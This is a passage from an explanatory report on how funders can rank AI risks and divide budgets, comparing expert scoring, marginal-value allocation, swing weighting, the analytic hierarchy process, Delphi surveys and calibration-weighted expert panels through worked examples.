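# Markets, auctions and budget allocation versus expert-assigned weights for ranking AI risks

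## What a ranking of AI risks has to decide

Artificial intelligence can cause familiar harms, such as fraud and false information. It could also cause new ones, such as by helping people build biological weapons or by acting against the wishes of the people running it. Governments, AI companies and charitable funders all spend money on reducing these harms, but none of them can work on everything at once, so they need some way of deciding what comes first.

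A funder usually ranks AI risks by asking experts to score each one and averaging the scores. Elicitation is any structured way of getting people to state their beliefs or values, and a priority weight is a number saying how much one risk or criterion counts relative to the others. Other methods require participants to give something up when they state a view. Participants divide a fixed budget, bid in an auction, give to a fund that matches donations, or trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens.

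Experts have long ranked risks in fields other than AI. In 1987 the staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked the problems under the agency's authority and compared the ranking with its spending. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* recounts that the spending had followed public concern, as measured by opinion polls, more closely than the staff's ranking. The agency's ten regional offices and many states and cities later made their own rankings. Hammitt nevertheless concludes that ranking risks is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for allocating money to reduce them, because a budget holder needs to know more than which risks are biggest.

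### Four questions behind one score

A single "priority score" usually mixes answers to four questions. How likely is the harm, and how bad would it be? How do different kinds of harm trade off against each other? How much would the next dollar reduce the harm? And how should the budget be split?

How likely a harm is and how large it would be are questions of fact, even when the answers are uncertain. For example, a forecast that AI-assisted cyberattacks will cause $100 billion of damage by 2030 will turn out right or wrong. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the US standards institute's voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, defines risk as a combination of only these two quantities.

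Comparing different kinds of harm requires value judgments. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving gives the example of choosing between raising 100,000 people's incomes by 10% for a year and preventing 1,000 cases of tuberculosis. Its staff convert both into a common unit, using research on how people value health and income. GiveWell (2026), which evaluates charities, also says that its estimates depend on philosophical values, such as the weight of extra income against a death averted. A scoring guide for AI risks can contain an unnoticed conversion rate between harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, defined "catastrophic" as, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Anyone who treats those two thresholds as equal is valuing a death at $100,000, and Saeri and colleagues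 warn that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

Hammitt points out that experts on risk have no special authority on such exchange rates. A panel cannot avoid them by counting lives either, because people do not value all lives saved equally. In a nationwide survey that Hammitt describes, the median respondent sometimes preferred one programme to another only if it saved twice as many lives. For example, a programme to reduce radon in homes had to save twice as many lives as a workplace smoking ban.

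Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar spent on something, given what has already been spent. The effect of that dollar is again a matter of fact, but it is hard to check because we can't observe what happens both with and without the grant. Marginal value also depends on the value question, because measuring "good" means adding up lives, money and whatever else the spending protects.

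Once those answers are in, splitting the budget is mostly arithmetic, but some value judgements remain. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard known as ISO 31000, says that an organisation justifying a measure should consider its obligations and the views of the people affected, as well as economics. Fairness can also conflict with limiting the worst possible death toll. Hammitt compares a town where 1,000 people each face a one-in-a-thousand chance of death with a town where two people each face a one-in-two chance. The expected number of deaths is one in both towns. Spreading the risk over 1,000 people looks fairer, but it makes more than two deaths possible, which cannot happen in the second town.

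People also get the arithmetic of combined risks wrong. When Elga, Zhu and Griffiths asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks (risks to humanity's survival), participants spread the money more evenly than was optimal. Humanity has to survive every risk, so the survival probabilities multiply, and raising one from 4% to 9% does more good than raising another from 40% to 80%. The multiplication matters less when each risk is small. If the survival probabilities are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the lower one is worth only 10% more than the same improvement to the higher one.

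### A $10 million example

An invented example shows how far a severity ranking can lead a budget astray. A fund has $10 million for three lines of work: A, against AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks; B, against loss of control of AI systems; and C, against AI-generated false information. Suppose the fund has already settled its trade-offs and measures all good in one unit. After x million dollars, the marginal value of another million is

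- 12 − 2x for A,
- 10 − x for B,
- 4 − x for C.

This kind of statement, which shows how marginal value falls as a project receives more money, is called a marginal-value curve. At least one philanthropic fund has its evaluators draw such curves directly. The total value of spending x on a line is the area under its curve, which is 12x − x² for A, 10x − x²/2 for B and 4x − x²/2 for C.

Suppose a panel scores the severity of the three risks at 3.5, 3.4 and 3.1 out of 5. The scores add up to 10, so splitting the $10 million in proportion to them gives A $3.5 million, B $3.4 million and C $3.1 million. The value is 29.75 from A, 28.22 from B and about 7.6 from C, or 65.6 in all. With this split, another million would be worth 5 in A, 6.6 in B and 0.9 in C, so moving some money from C to B would raise the total.

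The fund should keep moving money until no move helps, which happens when marginal value is the same in every line that receives any. If the fund ignores C at first and splits its $10 million between A and B, with a as A's share in millions, equal marginal values require 12 − 2a = 10 − (10 − a), so a = 4. A gets $4 million, B gets $6 million, and the marginal value in each is 4. C's marginal value starts at 4 and falls as it receives money, so C gets nothing. The total value is 32 + 42 = 74.

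| Rule for splitting $10 million | A | B | C | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $3.33m | $3.33m | $3.33m | 64.4 |
| In proportion to severity scores | $3.5m | $3.4m | $3.1m | 65.6 |
| The same, reading each point as ten times the harm | $4.56m | $3.62m | $1.82m | 69.2 |
| Equal marginal value | $4m | $6m | $0 | 74 |

Dividing the budget by the panel's scores does very little better than dividing it equally, because the scores are so close together. Real scores can be even closer. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the top five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49. A five-point scale also doesn't measure amounts of harm. If each extra point meant ten times the harm, the same scores would produce a noticeably better split, though still not the best one. Funding only the top-ranked line would be worse than any of these splits, because A can use only $6 million and the total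 would stop at 36.

Giving C nothing does not mean that false information is harmless, because if the fund had an eleventh million, the best plan would give $200,000 of it to A and $400,000 each to B and C. The best split also depends on what others spend. If another donor had already put $6 million into B, the fund's best split would be $5.2 million for A and $2.4 million each for B and C, with the same severity scores.

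Scores also depend on how risks are grouped. Hammitt found this weakness in environmental rankings, where air pollution may rank high as a single item while some of its component pollutants rank low. If the panel split A into biological attacks and cyber attacks and gave each a 3.5, proportional shares would raise A's total from $3.5 million to about $5.2 million.

### Spending in proportion to expected harm

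ISO 31000 contains no rule that organisations should allocate mitigation effort in proportion to expected harm, although Saeri and colleagues write that it advises this. Under the standard, an organisation compares its risks with its own criteria, which should reflect its values, objectives and resources, to see where it needs to do more. One permitted outcome is to "do nothing further". When the organisation chooses a measure, it should balance the expected benefits against "costs, effort or disadvantages of implementation". This is closer to comparing marginal values than to allocating money by the size of each risk.

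NIST comes closer to the common advice. In its framework, it advises prioritising resources by "the assessed risk level and potential impact" and giving the highest risks the most urgent attention. This gives the order in which to address risks, but not what share of resources each should get. The framework's list of actions also ranks the treatment of risks by impact, likelihood "and available resources or methods", so the ranking depends partly on what can be done. NIST is also writing for organisations that manage their own AI systems and can withdraw a dangerous one, which a grantmaker cannot do. Both texts may change, as ISO has listed its standard for revision and NIST is already revising the framework.

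How much risk reduction is lost by funding risks in proportion to their scores depends on how much each risk falls as spending on it rises. In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) simulated formulas such as risk = probability × impact, under conditions chosen to favour them. For a given cost, the formulas could achieve as little as 60% of the risk reduction of the best decisions. An index of risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with the smallest budgets. The index's advantage is probably smaller in practice, because these were simple test problems and real estimates of risk reduction are much less certain.

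That uncertainty is the best argument for ranking risks anyway, because judging actions takes far more information than judging risks. Hammitt accepts a ranking of risks as a substitute for a ranking of actions when the largest risks are also the cheapest to reduce by a given amount. This tends to be true when reducing people's exposure costs about the same for each risk.

Exact proportionality needs a stronger condition. Suppose spending x on a line produces value w ln x, so that every doubling of spending brings the same gain. Marginal value is w/x, and equalizing it across lines makes each x proportional to its w. If a doubling of spending also removes the same fraction of every risk, w is proportional to expected harm and the common advice is correct. But that advice applies to everyone's combined spending on each line, so a fund entering a crowded field should fill the gaps others have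 left rather than divide its own money in proportion.

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives some reason to expect returns of this shape. It describes a hypothetical field with many unrelated problems, whose difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude and don't depend on their benefits. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each new group of problems takes about ten times as much effort as the last and brings roughly the same benefit. The pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or where one discovery outweighs the rest, and a new line of AI safety research may well be in one of those situations.

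According to the forum post *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but modelled GiveWell's returns with a curve that flattens more slowly. On that curve, the marginal value of a budget line is w divided by x to the power 0.375, where w is its weight and x is its spending, so a line with twice the weight of another should get more than six times the money. Even a funder with perfect weights therefore needs to know the shape of the curve to turn them into dollars.

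Equalising marginal value assumes that returns fall from the first dollar, but a laboratory or research team may achieve nothing until it reaches a workable size. In *Resource Allocation When Projects Have Ranges of Increasing Returns*, Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2007) show that if marginal returns rise before they fall, a small enough budget should all go to one project. The rule as used here also treats the budget lines as separate. In *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) finds that when projects' uncertain effects are correlated, working down any priority list can fail to select the best set of projects. The effects of A and B would be correlated if both relied on the same method of monitoring AI systems.

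### Stating a weight and paying for one

Whatever question they are asked, panel members normally give up nothing when they score a risk. Suppose ten experts produced the averages of 3.5, 3.4 and 3.1, and one of them, who thinks each risk deserves a 3, exaggerates to help B by submitting 1, 5 and 1 instead. The averages become 3.3, 3.6 and 2.9, and B's proportional share rises by about $270,000, from $3.4 million to about $3.67 million.

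Honest answers can be uninformative too when respondents have nothing at stake. Hammitt describes a survey about covering waste-oil ponds in which migrating birds die. Respondents would pay an estimated $59 to save 2,000 birds a year, $59 to save 20,000 and $71 to save 200,000. Hammitt allows that they may have had a reason, since someone can object to birds dying in oil whatever the number. Even so, a funder can learn little from such answers about how much more the larger number matters.

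A mechanism can require people to spend or risk money, credits that are scarce but worthless outside the exercise, or reputation, as when a forecaster's errors go on a public record. Each gives people a reason to keep their strongest claims for what they care about or know best. But a mechanism is incentive-compatible only if each participant does best by answering honestly, and many of these mechanisms are not. Suppose ten experts each have $1 million of the fund to divide between A and B. One of them believes A should get $4 million in total and B $6 million, and would honestly put $400,000 into A and $600,000 into B. If the other nine have already given $4 million to A and $5 million to B, this expert does best to put the whole million into B. The fund reaches the right split, but anyone who reads this expert's allocation as their opinion of A will be badly wrong.

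Payment also works differently for facts and for values. When people bet on whether an event will happen, the outcome settles who was right, and money passes to the more accurate bettors. No outcome settles how many deaths are as bad as the loss of a democracy. A bid on that question shows what a person will give up, which depends partly on their wealth, so a rich participant with a mild preference can outbid a poor one with a strong preference. Giving everyone the same number of credits removes the advantage of wealth but doesn't determine whose values the fund should follow.

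## Collecting weights from an expert panel

A funder who wants weights from experts has to choose a panel, define what its members will rate, fix a scale, collect the answers, show members each other's reasoning and combine the results. A careless choice at any step can change the ranking even if the experts' views about AI stay the same.

### Running the panel

Panel members need to know the subject, but the people who know a risk best often work on it and would benefit if it ranked first. Saeri and colleagues accepted anyone with at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and they let people nominate themselves. A funder may want other people to answer questions of value. The UK government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) distinguishes stakeholders, whose values the result should reflect, from participants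 who join because of what they know.

Next, the organisers define each item on the list. No two items should cover the same harm, and no item should be a means to another. To separate means from ends, the manual suggests asking "Why do you care about that?" until there is no further reason to give. Someone who wants AI companies to report accidents probably wants this because it would lead to fewer accidents, so a list with both items would count one concern twice.

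The scale needs a time limit, a description of the future that members should imagine, and an example for each point. Saeri and colleagues tested their scale on six people who talked through their answers. The scale had first counted a loss of $10 billion as catastrophic, but some AI risks already cost more than that each year, so Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion.

Members then answer separately, give their reasons and skip questions they don't know enough to answer. A Delphi study surveys experts anonymously in rounds. Between rounds, they see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity should stop members from deferring to famous colleagues, and reading other people's reasons can clear up disagreements that exist only because members understood a question differently.

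The manual describes a quicker version for a single meeting. Everyone writes down a weight without discussion, the group sees the spread, and the people with the highest and lowest weights explain their reasons. After a general discussion, a few members settle the weight, usually the decision maker's representatives or senior people with a broad view. This deliberately lets status influence the weights again, because the decision maker has to answer for them.

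Organisers usually average the answers, which works better for facts than for values. If half a panel thinks a death is as bad as losing $1 million and the other half says $10 million, the average is $5.5 million, a figure nobody on the panel chose. The manual's alternative is to repeat the calculation with two or more sets of weights. Sometimes the same option wins despite the disagreement about weights.

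### Direct rating, best–worst choice and paired comparison

The simplest method is direct rating, in which panel members give each item a number, such as a score from 1 to 5 for how serious a risk is. This takes seconds per item and suits long lists, but a member can rate everything as serious. Some organisers therefore ask members to divide 100 points among the items. In the manual's running example, a family choosing a toaster gives 30 points to price, 25 to an adjustable slot and 5 to a reheat setting.

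In best–worst choice, members see a few items at a time and pick the most serious and the least serious. With four items, these two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Each item appears in several sets. Its score can be the number of "most serious" picks minus the number of "least serious" picks, divided by the number of times it appeared. An item that appeared 50 times, with 20 picks as most serious and 5 as least serious, scores 0.3. Members can't rate every item as highly serious, so the scores spread out. But the scores are only relative, so a list of trivial risks could produce the same spread as a list of deadly ones.

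Paired comparison shows members two items at a time. Twenty-four risks make 276 pairs, so each member normally sees only some of them.

The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty published in 1980, turns paired comparisons into weights. Members state how many times more important one item is than another, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. If A counts twice as much as B, and B three times as much as C, then A should count six times as much as C, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the analyst calculates the weights that fit them best and measures how inconsistent they are. Members compare the criteria first, then the options under each criterion, and the analyst adds up each option's weighted scores.

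### Swing weighting

All of these questions can go wrong if they are about how important something is in general. The father in the toaster example cared most about even toasting. His elder daughter pointed out that every toaster on their shortlist toasted more evenly than average, so evenness could hardly help them choose. The family gave it half as many points as price.

Swing weighting deals with this by having panel members compare the gap between the worst and best options on one criterion with the gap on another, and say how much each gap matters.

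In the hypothetical $10 million example, the fund had already decided how to trade off different kinds of harm. Swing weighting is one way to make those trade-offs. Suppose analysts estimate what $3 million would achieve in A (biological and cyber attacks), B (loss of control) and C (false information).

| Effect of $3 million (invented) | A | B | C | Swing, worst to best | Weight of the swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
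| Deaths prevented | 400 | 500 | 0 | 500 deaths | 100 |
| Financial losses prevented | $300m | $100m | $50m | $250m | 50 |
| Protection of elections (0–100) | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 points | 50 |

The panel first picks the swing that matters most, here the 500 deaths, and gives it a weight of 100. It judges that each of the other two swings matters half as much, so each gets a weight of 50. The analyst then scores each line on each criterion from 0 (the worst option) to 100 (the best), in proportion to where it falls between them. A scores 80 on deaths, 100 on financial losses and 0 on elections, so its total is (100 × 80 + 50 × 100 + 50 × 0) / 200 = 65. The totals for B and C are 60 and 25.

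The weights also set an exchange rate between deaths and financial losses. Preventing $250 million of losses counts half as much as preventing 500 deaths, so the panel treats one death as equal to $1 million of losses. Members who find that too low can change the weights before anyone uses them.

If a new estimate shows that C would prevent 375 deaths, the swing in deaths shrinks from 500 to 125, so the weight on deaths should fall from 100 to 25. The totals become 44 for A, 40 for C and 36 for B. If the panel instead leaves the weight at 100 because "lives matter most", the totals become 60 for B, 35 for A and 25 for C, and B overtakes A even though only the estimate for C has changed.

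After adding up the scores, the analyst should change the weights and check whether the ranking changes. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), the current UK guidance, gives an example in which a modest change in weights moves option C ahead of option A. However, C's score on the first criterion is 40 in the table of raw scores and 80 in the later tables. With a score of 40, A would stay first under both sets of weights, so the apparent error affects the ranking more than the change in weights does. A panel should therefore check its scores as carefully as its weights.

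In its guidance, the UK Treasury allows departments to use swing weights to narrow a long list of options to a shortlist, but they must then switch to cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. It does not accept simple scoring and weighting, without the comparison of swings, at either stage.

### Rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process

The original analytic hierarchy process rescales the options' scores under each criterion so that they add up to one. Adding an option therefore lowers all the other options' scores, and it can lower some more than others.

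Suppose a panel gives equal weight to usefulness and feasibility, and scores each project by averaging its shares of the total on the two criteria. Project Q is four times as useful as project P, and P is three times as feasible as Q. P's shares are 0.2 for usefulness and 0.75 for feasibility, so P scores 0.475 and Q scores 0.525. If a third project identical to Q then applies, P's shares fall to 1/9 and 3/5, for a score of 0.356, and Q's fall to 4/9 and 1/5, for a score of 0.322. P now ranks ahead of Q, although the panel's comparison of the two hasn't changed.

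Valerie Belton and Tony Gear pointed out this kind of rank reversal in 1983. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) reviews 130 papers on rank reversal in methods of this type, 99 of them on the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). The usual remedy is a version of AHP called the "ideal mode", which divides each score by the best score on that criterion. P then gets 0.625 and Q gets 0.667, whether or not the copy applies. *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) acknowledges that ranks can change when options are added or removed, and presents the ideal mode as the version that preserves rank.

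The ideal mode doesn't protect against this when the newcomer is the best on some criterion. Suppose a new project is twice as useful as Q but barely feasible. The usefulness scores of P and Q are cut in half, and P moves ahead with 0.563 against 0.417. The panel can prevent this by doubling the weight on usefulness, because the usefulness scale now covers twice the range. Q then leads again, with 0.444 against 0.417. Belton and Gear gave this answer to their critics in 1985, and *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) also traces the problem to not adjusting the weights after rescaling. Leaving the weights unchanged is the same mistake as keeping a weight of 100 on deaths after the swing has shrunk.

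Saaty and Luis Vargas defended rank reversal as legitimate. Vargas later called it an acceptable feature of human behaviour and said that breaking an axiom of rational choice doesn't make it wrong. A funder who can pay for several projects has some reason to agree. Once Q has its money, a copy of Q may add little, so P may be the better second purchase. But in the original method, Q loses its lead as soon as the copy applies, even if the funder can afford only one project.

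### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran the largest expert panel covered here. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 categories of risk, which condense 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. Between rounds, members saw charts of the panel's answers and each other's anonymous comments, with AI-written summaries.

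Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which organisations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

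The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
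| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The mean severities are almost equal, but the chances of catastrophe look quite different. An average over five levels can hide the worst outcomes. For example, an expert who puts all 100 points on "substantial" harm gives a mean of 3, and so does one who puts 25 on negligible, 50 on substantial and 25 on catastrophic. On the study's scale, a substantial harm kills fewer than 100 people and a catastrophic one kills more than a million. The third column is therefore more useful to a funder who worries mainly about catastrophes.

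Even among these five risks, the order is weakly supported. All five intervals include chances of 17% and 18%. This overlap gives little reason to fund the first risk ahead of the fourth, though it doesn't prove that the risks are equal. Different groups also rated each risk, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so a risk may score higher because more pessimistic people chose to rate it.

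Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities (to 12%) and competitive dynamics (to 7%), and by about 9 for weapons and cyberattacks (to 12%). For AI misalignment, in which AI systems act against human goals, it fell by about 8, to 9%. Like dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and power centralization (11%) stayed above 10%. No risk fell below 5%.

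These falls are a poor measure of where money would do the most good. Saeri and colleagues warn that the larger falls could mean that a risk is easier to reduce, that work on it is already under way, or that it started higher and had further to fall. Their design can't separate these explanations. They kept the description of the mitigations short, because a figure such as a share of GDP might have anchored people's answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Without a budget attached to each fall, nobody can calculate the marginal value of spending from it.

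The order also changed with the question. All 272 experts could pick up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came 8th on this list but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their field more vivid, or that they care about harms that the severity scale misses. The two lists also came from different groups, since everyone could pick any concern but only self-described experts rated severity.

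The severity scale, which covers ten kinds of harm, also has problems. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that "authoritarian lock-in", which they count as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues also note that small changes to such thresholds could move a risk above or below the 10% line. The panel members were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and in forecasting tournaments such specialists have often given extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters did.

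### Ranking research and proposals

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how hard each risk would be to reduce. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to asking what a funder needs to know. For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so. For each area, respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with two statements: that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

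Forecasting which capabilities emerge as AI models grow came first, with a score of 21.25. Tests of whether AI can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second, with 20.22. Respondents also rated some areas as important but hard to advance with $10 million. Access control, which limits who can reach an AI system and how, averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for the effect of the money. On importance alone, it would have ranked above the weapons tests, which averaged 4.67.

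The survey collected too few answers per area. Respondents made 546 assessments, or about five per area, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas with too few. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its average importance rating would have been 4.5 and its promise score about 19.1, level with the area in fifth place. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

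O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had written key publications in each area, then asked respondents to rate the areas they knew. Many respondents were therefore probably judging whether their own field deserved $10 million. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favoured their own work. They found that 52 of the 53 respondents considered at least one area both important and tractable, and they call this a strong signal, but researchers who simply believe in what they do would probably answer in much the same way.

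O'Brien and colleagues define severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. Treating the two thresholds as equal implies a value of $100 million per death, a thousand times the value implied by the Delphi study's thresholds. This difference makes the two surveys' definitions of an important risk hard to compare.

Committees can also judge specific proposals instead of whole fields. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then studied full proposals,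 and 60 won funding.

The first screening eliminated about seven in eight applicants, and three in five of the rest succeeded, so most of the selection happened before the in-depth reviews. AISI's announcement gives no weights for its five criteria, so it is hard for outsiders to test whether other weights would have produced a different list. But a committee can improve what it judges, which a survey of fixed items cannot do. AISI, for example, helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their plans and budgets.

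A list of winners does not show whether the last pound would have done more good added to the best project's grant or given to the unfunded 61st project. *Multi-criteria analysis* suggests asking bidders what they would achieve at several levels of funding, so that the funder can support some bids in part. Those answers would also give a committee a few points on each project's marginal-value curve.

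### Asking the public to compare priorities

People with no training can do paired comparisons. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans, representative of the population by age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks in June 2023, participants picked the statement they preferred from pairs about what someone might want to ensure when making AI safe. They could also add their own statements, a format called a wiki survey. The final pool had 136 statements, 44 of them from participants, and each received a score based on its wins and losses.

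Participants wrote the five highest-scoring statements, which scored between 63 and 67. The top one was about making sure people understand AI systems and don't rely too much on something they don't understand. A fixed list from the organisers would have missed all five, which is a good argument for letting a panel add items before it rates them.

The scores are harder to interpret than the ranking suggests. One of the top five statements combined fact checking, hate speech, planned violence and harmful questions, so its high score doesn't show which of the four mattered to voters. Another was that AI should help people and not hurt them, which few people would vote against. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. But governance is mostly a means of reducing risks, so someone who ranks "oversight" above "misuse"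 may want oversight because it would prevent misuse. The moderators also removed statements they could not act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all, so the survey could not measure support for stopping AI development.

OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond to them, but had not committed to following them. According to the Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the company sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, joined a discussion with six participants and considered the findings in its wider work on public input.

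### Bunched scores, risk matrices and split categories

Scores often bunch together because each level of a scale covers too wide a range. In the Delphi study, "severe" physical harm runs from 100 deaths to 1 million, so two risks can differ by a factor of several thousand and both receive a 4. Organisers can instead ask for numbers of deaths or dollars, or use best–worst choice, which makes experts distinguish between items. If neither is possible, they can at least group risks with similar scores rather than publish an exact order.

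A risk matrix, which is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, makes the problem worse because it uses wide bands for both. The cell in which a risk falls sets its priority. Suppose a matrix has two bands for each, divided at a 10% chance and a $10 billion loss. An 11% chance of losing $11 billion, which is an expected loss of $1.2 billion, goes in the top cell. A 9% chance of losing $90 billion goes in a middle cell, although the expected loss is $8.1 billion.

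Cox criticised risk matrices for such errors in 2008 and warned that they can do worse than random choice when likely harms tend to be mild and severe harms unlikely. For example, if likelihood and severity are scored from 0 to 1, split into "low" and "high" at 0.5, and always add up to 0.75, every medium risk is smaller than every low one. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low on both scales, and the product is 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 is high on one scale and low on the other, so its overall rating is "medium", but the product is only 0.035. Keeping the original estimates and multiplying them avoids this error.

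Multiplying ratings, as in the promise score, needs similar care. If each extra point on both scales meant a tenfold increase, adding the ratings would be correct. Ratings of 5 and 3 would then tie with ratings of 4 and 4, whereas multiplying gives 15 and 16.

In experiments published in 1988, Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found that people gave an attribute more total weight when they saw it broken into parts. The Delphi study lists "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" as separate items, but Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in both. A funder who gave each category its own share of the budget might pay twice for the same danger.

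When people can pick only a few items, splitting a category may have the opposite effect. In the list of top concerns, 22.1% of experts chose disinformation and influence, and 21.6% chose loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts). If one category had covered both, between 22.1% and 43.7% would probably have chosen it, depending on how many picked both. It could have ranked first, ahead of weapons and cyberattacks.

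A panel can reduce the effect of splitting by weighting broad groups first and then dividing each group's weight among its parts. The weights still depend on the choice of groups, so it helps to give half the panel a different grouping and compare the totals. If the totals differ widely, the weights reflect the grouping as much as the experts' views.

### Exaggeration and Cooke's method

Using the median instead of the mean limits the damage one panel member can do by exaggerating, because a single extreme answer can shift the median only slightly. A group of members who favour the same field can still move it. For questions that no outcome will settle, some researchers propose the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the panel predicted.

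On questions of fact, organisers can check how accurate each expert is. Roger Cooke developed a method that gives experts more weight if they do well on test questions. These questions come from the same field as the real ones, and the organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high number, which the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below, respectively.

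If an expert who judges uncertainty perfectly answers 20 questions, about one true value should fall below the expert's low number, nine between the low and middle numbers, nine between the middle and high numbers, and one above the high number. To compare these expected counts with the real ones, the analyst adds up s ln(s/p) over the four ranges, where s is the share of true values that fell in a range and p is the expected share, and multiplies the sum by twice the number of questions. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfect judge would do at least this badly by chance, which the analyst looks up in a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom).

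Suppose one expert's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2. The calculation gives about 1.8 and a calibration score of about 0.62. For a badly overconfident expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, it gives about 20.4 and a score of about 0.0001.

An expert could get a good calibration score by always giving very wide ranges, so Cooke's method also scores how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the analyst can set it to zero if calibration falls below a chosen limit. Even if the overconfident expert scored three times as high for narrowness, the first expert would get more than a thousand times the weight. One or two people can therefore dominate the combined answer.

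Cooke and others have tested the method on data from dozens of past panels. In the fairest tests, researchers use some of the test questions to set the weights and score the combined answers on the rest. Weighted panels have mostly beaten simple averages in these tests, but by less than when researchers use the same questions for both steps. The decision analyst Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the advantage was not yet clear on questions that had not been used to set the weights.

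For AI risks, the organisers could set test questions about next quarter's reported cyber incidents or the scores of a model due for release. Accurate answers would be useful evidence about an expert's forecasts of cybercrime, but much weaker evidence about their forecasts of loss of control, which has no comparable record. An expert could also answer the test questions honestly, earn a high weight and then exaggerate on the question that decides the funding. The method can't help with trade-offs between kinds of harm, because these have no correct answers to test experts against.

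## Having evaluators divide a budget

Experts who score risks one at a time can rate all of them severe, but dividing a fixed budget forces them to make trade-offs, because whatever they give to one risk can't go to the others. Organisers can have experts divide points, imaginary money or real grant money.

### Dividing 100 points

In the simplest version, each participant divides 100 points among the risks, and the organiser averages the results. The points show proportions that a rating scale can hide, because participants have to decide whether a larger risk should get two or ten times as many points as a smaller one.

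Participants can still exaggerate when points are limited, because they lose nothing of their own by putting all their points on one item. In the earlier example, an expert who thought that all three lines of work deserved the same score could move about $270,000 of a $10 million fund to B by exaggerating on a five-point scale. With 100 points to divide, the same expert on a panel of ten could move about $670,000 by putting all of them on B instead of an honest 33. Quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on the same item uses more of a participant's budget than the last, is one way to discourage this.

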